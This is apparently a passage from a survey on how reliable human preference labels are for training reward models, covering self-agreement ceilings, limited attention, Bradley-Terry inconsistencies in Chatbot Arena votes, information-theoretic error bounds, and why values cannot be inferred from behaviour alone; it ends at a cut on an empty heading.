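A developer who knows only the average self-agreement, s, doesn't know how q varies from pair to pair. The best possible accuracy therefore has a range:

s ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

The lower limit holds because q exceeds q² + (1 − q)² by (2q − 1)(1 − q), which is never negative. For the upper limit, let d = 2q − 1, which measures how far the person is from guessing. The best accuracy is then (1 + the average of d) / 2, while s is (1 + the average of d²) / 2. An average can't exceed the square root of the average square, so the average of d is at most √(2s − 1), which gives the formula.

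If a person repeats 80 per cent of their labels when shown the same pairs again (s = 0.80), the best possible accuracy in predicting their labels is between 80 and 89 per cent. It is 80 per cent if the person is certain about 60 per cent of pairs and chooses at random on the other 40 per cent, because a perfect predictor, like the person labelling again, matches all of the certain labels and half of the random ones. It is 89 per cent if the person has the same 11.3 per cent error rate on every pair, since 0.887² + 0.113² = 0.80.

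Collecting more labels would show which response the person with a steady error rate favours in every pair, but it wouldn't help with the coin tosser's uncertain pairs, because the coin tosser has no favourite in those. Three labels per pair aren't enough to tell the two people apart, since both will give three matching labels on 70 per cent of pairs. Four labels can distinguish them, because the coin tosser will split two against two on 15 per cent of pairs and the other person on only 6 per cent.

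For the three-day retest, the formula gives a ceiling of 68 to 80 per cent overall, 74 to 85 per cent for strong preferences and 59 to 71 per cent for slight ones. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8 per cent of strong preferences correctly, so it could improve on these by about 1 to 12 points, depending on where the true ceiling lies.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, two randomly chosen experts agree on 71.4 per cent of labels. By the same algebra, the ceiling for predicting one expert's label is between 71.4 and 83 per cent. The paper describes 71.4 per cent as a practical upper bound for models trained on these labels, and attributes most of the remaining error of its own model, which scored 65.7 per cent, to ambiguous pairs. If the ceiling is closer to 83 per cent, the model may have much more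 left to learn.

Measured self-agreement is too high when labellers remember their earlier answers and repeat them. Suppose a labeller would agree with themselves 70 per cent of the time if they judged every pair afresh, but they remember their first answer on a third of the pairs and repeat it. Measured self-agreement will be 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.80. A developer using that figure will calculate a ceiling of 80 to 89 per cent, when the correct range for fresh judgements is 70 to 82 per cent. A longer gap between sessions reduces this problem but gives people more time to change their minds, which lowers self-agreement even if they were certain on both occasions.

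The ceiling limits how well a model can predict single labels, but not how well it can learn what a person values, because noise averages out over many labels. Low self-agreement is also consistent with the Bradley-Terry model. When two responses differ in reward by 1, Bradley-Terry predicts that people will choose the better one 73 per cent of the time, and so will make the same choice twice only 61 per cent of the time. High self-agreement, like high conformance, doesn't show that labels are valid.

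### When there may be no preference to measure

An inconsistent labeller may have a preference but report it unreliably, or may have no preference to report. Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades, and Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to preference labels. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political questions, people's answers at one time were only weakly related to their answers at another. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

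Other people have relevant views but combine them into a preference only when someone asks. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between gambles and also to price them. Many people choose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. One explanation is that people attend more to the odds when choosing and more to the amounts of money when naming a price. Slovic (1995) argued that people often have no complete ranking in their heads and construct their preferences from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time.

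Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response on this basis. They illustrate the four kinds with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100 and sometimes scored an identical reply more than once.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example of one person's scores for the same reply | Cases (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | 25 |
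| Constructed preference | A judgement that depends on what comes to mind | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Misreading or confusion about the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though not always a settled one | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement | 1 |

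The last column does not show how common each kind is among ordinary labels, because the researchers chose these 44 cases for their inconsistency. In every case, the scores are at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified each case by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, although a careless click would produce the same scores.

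It is less clear how often people in PRISM contradict themselves. Among 683 pairs of near-identical material scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of pairs. The paper also gives a rate of 56 per cent for the typical annotator, but that figure seems to come from a much wider search, which found about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. Many of those pairs are probably different replies to the same prompt, which a consistent person could score differently.

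### Does the wording change the answer?

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that made the same request in different words and found three pairs. In 17 per cent of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points.

Much of this looks like noise, because the average rating was almost the same for both versions in two of the three pairs. The third pair, two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, received average ratings of 80 and 65. If the two requests really are equivalent, the wording introduced a bias that more ratings would not remove. In four other pairs, the researchers considered one prompt clearly more harmful, but people rated the less harmful prompt at least 15 points higher in 8 per cent of cases.

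The paper claims that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. To identify these annotators, the researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators by this measure rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

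However, the appendix suggests that filtering has a smaller effect. In simulated panels of five, the majority verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when the panel came from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when it came from the less consistent half. The 18.6 per cent figure appears to add these two counts together (28 of 150). If so, filtering out the less consistent annotators would change the verdict for only 17 prompts, or about 11 per cent.

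That percentage also depends on the prompts. Li and colleagues deliberately selected many borderline cases, where a small shift in opinion can change the majority. The measure also penalises people who distinguish between mild and serious requests on the same theme, as a careful judge should. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on this basis would produce better reward models.

### Can people recognise their own choices?

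Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone swaps their choice. Each of 50 participants compared pairs of AI responses and explained each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants detected only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an explanation that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. After the swap, they praised the accuracy of the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet.

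People can evidently defend a choice they didn't make, so a fluent written justification is weak evidence of a settled preference. But the experiment doesn't show that they would have chosen differently if they had seen both responses again. The page showed only one response, and participants had little reason to suspect a trick. Some of their explanations drew on the response they had originally chosen, which suggests they remembered part of it.

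### Is there a true preference behind an unstable label?

If someone has no view about which of two greetings is better, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this by giving both greetings equal rewards. Random labels on such pairs waste money but do little other harm. Labels are more harmful when something irrelevant, such as length or position on the screen, sways most people's answers the same way, because the reward model will then learn it as if people valued it.

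Constructed preferences are harder to represent. A person who scores the neutral answer about Kanye West 87 when thinking about balance and 54 when thinking about directness may care about both. A single reward requires a fixed trade-off between them, which the person may never have made. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably treat someone picking A in 75 per cent of contexts as a weak preference. But that percentage depends on which contexts the developer includes, so it reflects the developer's choices as well as the labeller's values.

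The students who reconsidered their conflicting investment choices resolved most of the conflicts, and their final answers plausibly reflect what they really wanted. The labellers in the three-day retest could not reconsider their conflicting choices, because the researchers hid their earlier ones. Their 68 per cent self-agreement therefore measures how stable their quick judgements were, and may understate how stable their considered judgements would be.

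### Stable comparisons and stable rankings

People are much more consistent about clear cases. In PluriHarms, 89 per cent of people rated two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives within 15 points of each other, compared with 58 per cent for the two reactor requests. Datasets that concentrate on borderline cases therefore make human judgement look less stable than it is on ordinary prompts.

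Rankings built from many labels can also be far more stable than the labels themselves. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same advertisement in four different positions in a chatbot's answer, for each of 258 conversations, and had people compare the versions in pairs. They then repeatedly split the conversations into random halves and estimated each position's popularity separately in each half. The reliability of these estimates was 0.975 when the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label and 0.966 when it did not.

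Ai and colleagues warn that these figures do not define a ceiling on human performance. They describe the average popularity of only four positions, and a developer can know that most people prefer one position without being able to predict an individual label. An average over many raters can also be much more reliable than one rater's scores. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, reports that the average fluency score about 80 raters gave to English learners' speech had a reliability of 0.979, while a single rater's scores correlated with the consensus at only 0.62.

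Low agreement between people does not necessarily make a ranking unstable either. In *What Proves You Wrong*, people's agreement about research proposals was only 0.24, but the order of the four AI models stayed the same whichever annotator the researchers left out. Neither result rules out a shared bias. If all labellers favour confident writing, both halves of the data will contain that preference and the ranking will look reliable.

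### Labels as answers to a survey

Answers to a survey can depend on what people think the survey is for, and the same may be true of preference labels. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Some participants learned that their decisions would train an AI to play the game. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, part of the researchers' university, these participants were more likely to seek a fair share even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after learning that their decisions no longer trained the AI. The five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants each.

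These experiments show that people may use a choice to teach a machine how to behave as well as to get what they want for themselves. For example, a labeller might enjoy a flattering answer but reject it because they don't want chatbots to flatter people. That label would reflect how they think the system should behave rather than which answer they would enjoy. Clear instructions could tell labellers which of the two to judge. The experiments don't show how far preference labels shift, because the game is not a labelling task and labellers usually know that they are judging an AI.

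Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers build the checks used in good surveys into their data collection. In the cheapest version, each labeller sees 5 to 8 per cent of the items twice, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5 per cent of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. More expensive versions also vary the wording, change the order of the items or repeat the task after one or two weeks.

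The recommended minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per labeller is too few to judge an individual. If a person's true self-agreement is 80 per cent, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of 9 percentage points, which falls to 4 with 100 repeats. For a team of a hundred labellers, 20 repeats each would be enough to estimate average self-agreement to within two or three points. Repeats within a single session tend to overstate self-agreement because people can still remember their first answers. Even a large number of repeats will not identify a labeller who consistently misunderstands the question.

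## What can be recovered from labels given under limited attention?

When a labeller keeps changing their mind about which of two responses is better, the responses may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way the labeller rarely notices. A developer can safely ignore only the first case, but the Bradley-Terry model treats both alike because it equates an even split in the labels with equal rewards. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) works out what a learning algorithm can infer when people notice some differences more easily than others. Its analysis borrows from a branch of economics that treats attention as a limited resource that people allocate.

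### Rational inattention

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled people as if everything they observe had to pass through a communication channel of limited capacity before it could affect what they do. In the resulting theory, called rational inattention, people can't take in all the available information but can choose which parts to take in. This means they also choose which kinds of mistake to avoid, as Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt point out in their review of the field, *Rational Inattention* (2021).

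Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), applied the theory to choices among a few options. In one of their examples, a traveller knows how long the train takes but not how fast either of two buses is. If the train is at least as good as a fast bus, she should take it without looking anything up. If she knows exactly one bus is fast and a fast bus is better than the train, she should use all her attention to find out which bus is fast.

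In their model, information has a price, λ, for each unit of uncertainty that it removes. The amount a person buys corresponds roughly to the number of yes-or-no questions they would need to ask. For two options with values v₁ and v₂, the best strategy that still gathers some information leads to these choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = log(p₁ / p₂) + (v₁ − v₂) / λ

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of all such choices in which the person picks each option. If nothing distinguishes the options in advance, the shares are equal and the first term disappears, leaving the Bradley-Terry formula with a rationality coefficient of 1/λ. Doubling the stakes has the same effect as halving λ.

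The first term matters when people have expectations. Suppose a labeller has learned that the longer of two answers is better 80 per cent of the time. A correct label is worth 1 to them, a wrong one is worth 0, and λ is 0.5. If they use their attention as well as possible, they will label 88 per cent of pairs correctly. They will choose the longer answer on 98 per cent of the pairs where it is better, but also on 53 per cent of the pairs where it is worse. If λ rises to 1, they do best to stop reading and always pick the longer answer. A labeller who uses their attention sensibly can therefore be wrong on most pairs of a recognisable type.

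The theory describes people only approximately. In laboratory experiments that Maćkowiak and colleagues review, people paid more attention when the stakes were higher, but some of their choices did not fit the theory's measure of how much attention a task takes. In one design, people saw 100 red and blue balls and had to choose an action based on how many were blue. Under the theory, telling 49 blue balls from 51 takes as much attention as telling 10 from 90, although the second task is plainly easier.

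### Close comparisons and hidden ones

Xing describes preference labels with an equation of the same form:

log-odds of a label = default + attention multiplier × true difference in value

The true difference is the one the person would find after considering everything relevant. The default covers anything else that influences the choice, such as a habit of picking the longer answer or the one on the left. The attention multiplier, β, works like the rationality coefficient but can differ between comparisons. The economic theory motivates this equation but doesn't prove that real labels follow it, so Xing's results hold only to the extent that they do.

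The equation allows two very different comparisons to produce the same labels. In this table the default is zero:

| Comparison | True difference | Attention multiplier | Log-odds | Choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| Hidden | 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| Obvious | 5 | 1 | 5 | 99.3% |

The close comparison might be between two recipes that differ in a few phrases. In the comparison with the hidden difference, one long medical answer might recommend a drug that is dangerous to take with another drug mentioned in the prompt. A reward model trained on these labels will give the dangerous answer almost the same score as the safe one.

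Hidden differences can also mislead an algorithm that chooses which pairs to send to labellers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label carries the most information about the difference in reward when people split evenly, so the algorithm may look for even splits. But the information in a label also depends on the square of the attention multiplier. A label for the hidden pair therefore carries 1/2,500 as much information about the true difference as a label for the close pair. The algorithm could spend much of its budget on comparisons that labellers can hardly judge.

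### When one reward scale cannot fit

If attention were equally limited in every comparison and there were no defaults, the learned rewards would all shrink by the same factor, so their ranking would still be correct. Unequal attention is more harmful because it can produce choices that no single scale describes.

There is an exact test for this. On a single scale, the log-odds of A over B equal A's reward minus B's. Around a loop of options, each reward is added once and subtracted once, so the total must be zero:

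(A over B) + (B over C) + (C over A) = 0

Conversely, if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of compared options, a developer can set one option's reward to zero and find the other rewards by adding log-odds along any path from that option, because all paths give the same answer.

Xing gives an example with three options that fails the test. Their true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C might be two drafts of the same answer, so the line where C goes wrong stands out. A has a different structure and takes more effort to compare with either of them. With log-odds of a moderate size, the example looks like this:

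| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Log-odds | People choosing the first | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right about every pair, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 instead of zero. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of labels for each pair, with C set to zero, gives A a reward of 0.98 and B 1.11. The model therefore ranks B first, although A is better and most people prefer it to B.

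When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their total number of wins. With 100 labels per pair, A wins 120 times (60 against B and 60 against C), and B wins 128 times (40 against A and 88 against C). The ranking reverses because B's advantage over C is easy to see, so B wins more often against C than A does.

The calculation is simpler when all the preferences are weak, because the fit then becomes an ordinary least-squares problem. Taking the log-odds of A over B as the unit, the three observed values are 1, 1 and 5. With C's reward at zero, the algorithm picks the rewards a and b that minimise:

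(a − b − 1)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 5)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2 and 2b − a = 4. The solution is a = 8/3 and b = 10/3, so B again ranks above A. More labels in the same proportions would only increase the algorithm's confidence in this ranking.

In the least-squares version, A moves ahead of B once labellers see the A–B pair more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. The learned ranking therefore depends partly on which comparisons the developer happened to collect, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's values.

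Rewards can pass the loop test and still be wrong. Suppose every labeller favours polished writing, and this adds a fixed bonus to each answer's reward. The bonuses cancel around every loop, so the test can't detect them. If A is better than B by 1 but B's bonus is larger than A's by 2, the log-odds of A over B are −1 and only 27 per cent of labellers choose A. The Bradley-Terry model can fit such labels perfectly while ranking the answers in the wrong order.

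### Why choices alone cannot separate the causes

A more flexible reward model does not solve this problem. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose A over B, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.4. Many explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | True difference (A − B) | Attention multiplier | Default towards A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A is much better, but few people notice | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
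| B is better, but A looks better | −1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

We can recover only the total in the last column from labels. Xing proves that, for any choice probabilities and any rewards, some combination of defaults makes the rewards consistent with the probabilities. More labels give a more precise estimate of the total but leave its three parts unknown.

If labelers have no default to fall back on when they aren't paying attention, limited attention can weaken the preference in their labels but can't reverse it. The majority choice then shows which response is better, though not by how much. Developers can cancel a default based on position by swapping which response appears on the left. They can't cancel a default toward longer or more polished responses this way, because length and polish belong to the response itself.

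Varying how much attention labellers give can reveal more. Suppose labellers in a hurry choose B over A 60 per cent of the time, and labellers with an hour choose B 52 per cent of the time. If the extra time raised the attention multiplier without changing the default, the shift towards A means that A is better, even though most people in both groups chose B. However, it is doubtful that the default stays the same, because some context effects grow stronger when people deliberate for longer.

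Economists have used a related method on supermarket data. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a study of shoppers who paid more per unit for large packages of laundry detergent. The stores displayed the same packages differently. By assuming that displays change shoppers' beliefs but not their preferences, the researchers could estimate how much of this buying behaviour came from inattention.

Response times may also add information. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true differences. The attention multiplier varied sixfold across people, which implies that at the smallest difference the least sensitive person would be right about 61 per cent of the time and the most sensitive about 94 per cent.

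A single choice in this experiment contained 0.33 bits of information about the size and direction of the difference, but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. The response time contained 0.035 bits about the size, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing suggests that response times could help distinguish a tie from a large difference that people have failed to resolve. But the experiment had no hidden differences like the one in the medical example. A labeller who overlooks a dangerous drug combination may take just as long as one comparing two equally good answers.

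### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Real votes fail the loop test, but by a small margin. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Xing started with 57,477 of these comparisons, dropped ties, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

Xing split the log-odds into a part that a single scale can represent and a cyclic remainder, which made up 4.2 per cent of the total squared size. Some remainder appears by chance in any finite sample, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a Bradley-Terry model with the same number of votes per pair. The cyclic share averaged 2.5 per cent in these simulations and reached 4.2 per cent or more in about 0.8 per cent of them (p = 0.008).

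The result remained significant when Xing required at least 50 or 200 votes per pair (p = 0.046 and 0.008, respectively). Counting each tie as half a win for both models raised the p-value to 0.06. The excess was largest for coding prompts (8.1 per cent, against an expected 4.5) and absent for mathematics. Coding answers may take more attention to judge, but their excess could also be chance (p = 0.088).

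Limited attention is only one possible cause, because the analysis pools votes from many people on many prompts. Pooling alone can break the rule. Suppose half the prompts are about coding and half about writing, and that a single scale fits each kind perfectly:

| Pair | Coding | Writing | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B over C | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| A over C | 90% | 90% | 90% |

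In the pooled votes, a single scale that fits the first two rows predicts that A will beat C 84 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 90. Differences in taste between voters can produce the same kind of gap. Researchers can't easily check this, because Arena's data don't identify voters and one person may have voted many times, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes. Repeat voting could also make the p-values too small, since the simulations treat all votes as independent.

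*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a much larger analysis, gives clearer evidence that sensitivity varies between pairs. Across 1.8 million Arena votes, the log-odds between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times what the Bradley-Terry model predicts, which would turn a predicted 60–40 split into about 64–36. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation of model and 1.12 for models from the same company. The effect was related to how similarly the two models worded and formatted their answers. This fits the example of the two drafts, where people can concentrate on the few details that differ.

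Neither study gives evidence that unequal attention has substantially changed the leaderboard's order. In Xing's data, using a single scale lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, correcting for similarity barely changed the order of the models. However, a leaderboard averages over thousands of prompts, which could hide large errors on a few of them. Those errors would matter for a reward model, which has to score individual answers.

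### What more labels buy

When people are right more often than not, and make their errors independently, a majority vote improves on a single label. When they are more often wrong, it makes matters worse:

| Chance that each judge is right | 1 judge | 5 judges | 25 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 58% | 66% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

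The middle row resembles a case where the difference between the answers is hidden and people have no default to fall back on. They are right slightly more often than not, so enough labels will identify the better answer. The bottom row requires a default that favours the worse answer, such as a preference for length when the shorter answer is better.

An average accuracy of 70 per cent doesn't guarantee the improvement in the top row. Suppose judges are right 90 per cent of the time on 60 per cent of pairs, and 40 per cent of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 70 per cent. A vote among five judges raises it to only 72 per cent, and a vote among 25 lowers it to 66. With an unlimited number of judges it falls to 60 per cent, because the majority is then right on all the easier pairs and wrong on all the others. Before paying for more votes, a developer needs to know whether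 errors cluster on particular pairs.

Xing calculates how many labels are necessary when attention is low but nothing tilts the choice. Suppose an algorithm knows that two answers differ in value by d, and has to decide which is better with a chance of error of at most a. Any method then needs at least this many independent labels:

number of labels ≥ 4(1 − 2a)² / (β²d²)

For a difference of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of error, the numbers are:

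| Attention multiplier | One label is right | Minimum from the formula | Labels a majority vote needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 13 | about 43 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 324 | about 1,080 |

No method can succeed with fewer labels than the formula gives, and a simple vote needs about three times that number. In both columns, the developer needs about 100 times as many labels when attention falls to a tenth. If β is zero, no number of labels is enough.

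The square in the formula also affects how a developer should spend a fixed budget. When preferences are weak, paying people to spend twice as long on each comparison halves the number of labels, but it is still worthwhile if it raises the attention multiplier by more than about 41 per cent, because each label then contains more than twice as much information. Beyond some point, doubling the time will raise attention by less than that, and the money is better spent on more labels.

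The same principle applies to learning a whole reward function. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely candidates, so identifying the right one takes 10 bits of information. Suppose also that when two candidates disagree most about a comparison, one rates the first option higher by 1 and the other rates the second higher by 1. Xing's bound then implies that an algorithm needs at least 12 labels to be right 90 per cent of the time when β is 1, and at least 1,110 when β is 0.1. These minimums apply even if the algorithm chooses each comparison based on earlier answers, so careful selection helps only to the extent that it finds comparisons people can judge.

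### Is there an error floor that data cannot cross?

In Xing's calculation, each label adds a little information about the same reward function, so the minimum possible error falls as labels accumulate. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that if human feedback has limited capacity, error has a lower bound that does not depend on dataset size.

Cao models feedback in two stages. A person's values first become an internal judgement, and the judgement then becomes a signal such as a label or a comment. Each stage can lose information, and the signal can contain no more than the narrower stage lets through. The bound on error comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If the aim is to pick the right target out of M equally likely ones, and every wrong pick is equally bad, it reads:

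error ≥ 1 − (capacity in bits + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possible targets, log₂ M is 10. If the signal carries 4 bits, the error is at least 1 − 5/10, or 50 per cent. To bring the bound down to 10 per cent, the signal would have to carry 8 bits.

The mathematics is correct, but the bound covers a narrower case than a dataset of repeated labels. In Cao's definitions, the learner receives one signal for each target and must then act. The other examples concern other targets, drawn independently, so they contain no information about the current one. Adding more of them can't help, so the size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula.

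Labels for a reward model usually work differently, because many of them bear on the same set of values. Two independent 4-bit signals about one 10-bit target can carry up to 8 bits, which lowers the bound on error from 50 to 10 per cent. Three can carry up to 12 bits, and the bound then no longer rules out any error rate. Christiano and colleagues successfully trained agents on large numbers of choices between two video clips, each of which carries at most 1 bit. If that limit applied to the whole dataset, the error for a 10-bit target would be at least 80 per cent however many choices were collected.

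Additional signals help only if they contain new information. Suppose the target is the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and each signal reveals four of them. If different signals reveal different answers, three signals could cover all ten. If every signal reveals the same four, the learner has to guess the other six, and will get all six right only one time in 64, however many signals it receives.

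Cao's two stages also show why asking someone to repeat themselves may not help. If a person forms one judgement and reports it ten times, the ten reports can't contain more information than the judgement did. Having that person reread the two responses, or having someone else read them, may add information.

Cao's limit does apply when a system gets only one signal about what someone wants. If a user types an ambiguous request and the system must act immediately, data from other people can't establish what this user meant. It can show which meanings are common, which makes guessing easier, but the bound leaves this out because it assumes that all targets are equally likely.

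Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, makes the broader claim that any system learning mainly from human signals has a minimum error above zero, which more data and larger models cannot remove. The paper calls this limit human-bounded intelligence and derives versions of it from six areas of theory, including information theory and causal inference.

The main theorem largely assumes its conclusion. One of its premises is that the model that best fits the human signals differs from the model that best performs the real task by some positive amount of error. A system that fits the signals perfectly will therefore have at least that much error. The theorem doesn't establish whether the premise holds for a given set of labels, which is the hard part.

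The paper also counts random annotation noise as part of the permanent error. But noise that scatters evenly around the truth averages out over many labels, so it slows learning without causing permanent error. The information-theoretic version of the theorem has the same restriction as Cao's, because it allows only one limited signal per target.

A system trained on human preferences can still learn the best available behaviour when human bias varies between behaviours. For example, if people exaggerate every difference in quality by the same factor, their bias varies between behaviours, but the best behaviour still gets the highest score. Another of the theorems, that any such variation must lead to worse behaviour than the best available, is therefore false.

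The experiments don't establish a floor either. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on up to 16,000 pairs from a public preference dataset. The models correctly predicted 35 to 37 per cent of held-out labels after training on 2,000 pairs, and 44 to 46 per cent after 16,000. Between 8,000 and 16,000 pairs, accuracy rose slightly for two models and fell slightly for the third. All three stayed below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, which suggests a fault in the training or scoring. The held-out labels were also human judgements, so the test couldn't measure how far the models were from the truth.

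In another experiment, on school mathematics problems, a score representing human judgement picked the correct solution from a pair 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy reached 100 per cent when the researcher gave enough weight to a second score from the answer key. This shows that an answer key is useful, but not that human labels could not have done better.

One of the paper's results holds however many labels are collected. If people would give every possible label with exactly the same probability under two different truths, their labels cannot distinguish between the two, no matter who gives the labels or how independent they are. In Xing's equation, this happens when the attention multiplier is zero. For example, suppose 10 per cent of computer programs contain a back door that none of the available labellers can detect. A learner with only their labels can do no better than assume that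 every program is safe, and it will be wrong about 10 per cent of them. Running the programs on unusual inputs might still reveal the back doors.

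## Can an algorithm correct for the limits by modelling the judge?

If a developer knows that labellers give every long answer a bonus, an algorithm can subtract the bonus and recover what the labellers think of the content. The same idea could work for other errors if the developer models how a person turns values into choices, mistakes included, and then reasons backwards from the choices to the values. This can improve labels that people have already given. But the mistakes are hard to identify, because nobody can observe a person's values directly and compare them with the choices.

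### Opposite values, same behaviour

As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved, behaviour alone can't settle the matter. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the reward function into actions. All of the person's skills, biases and slips belong to the planner. Suppose Ana always orders tea instead of coffee. At least three descriptions of her fit:

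| Ana's planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Orders tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

In the first row Ana likes tea. In the second she dislikes it and always acts against her own interests, and in the third she doesn't care. Watching her order again won't show which row is right, because all three predict that she will order tea every time.

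In the general case, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce exactly that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the algorithm already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to observe.

Preference labels have the same problem. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of a choice equal β times the difference in reward, so they stay the same if β and all the rewards change sign. Developers avoid this by requiring β to be positive, which is an assumption about people rather than something learned from the labels.

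A person's values can be just as hard to infer when she acts sensibly but we don't know what she believes. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have guessed from his confident play that his hand is stronger. Calling is sensible in both cases, so it doesn't show whether she wants to win or lose. Watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards helps only if we assume that she has the same goal then and is competent at pursuing it.

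### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Putting a minus sign in front of both makes the program only very slightly longer, so the explanation that Ana likes tea is about as simple as the explanation that she hates it and always chooses badly.

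Some useless explanations of a person's behaviour are also about as simple as any explanation can be. One of them gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which implies that the person never makes a mistake. This explanation takes hardly any more code than a description of the behaviour itself. Every other explanation must also generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter.

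A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. For instance, it would have to include the reason an irrelevant number shifts people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this at length but state it as a conjecture. An explanation's length also depends on the programming language, and they exclude as unreasonable any language designed to give the right answer a one-character name. The conjecture isn't essential, since a tie between a reward function and its exact opposite is already a serious problem.

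### Assumptions that break the tie

People work out what others want all the time, so they must be adding assumptions to what they see. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a mistake. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) examined three such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This rules out explanations that use a different planner for each task, but it doesn't rule out the reversed Ana, who can choose badly everywhere. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that we know what the person wants in some of the tasks. If we know that Ana wants tea at one café and she orders it there, she isn't choosing the worst option, so we can trust her orders at similar cafés.

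A developer can create tasks of the last kind by telling labellers which reward function to use, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did in the delivery game. The assumption about similar tasks is the weak point because, as Shah and colleagues note, people probably have different biases in different tasks. A developer who studies a labeller's mistakes about delivery routes may therefore learn little about that labeller's mistakes with medical advice.

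### Building a particular bias into the inference

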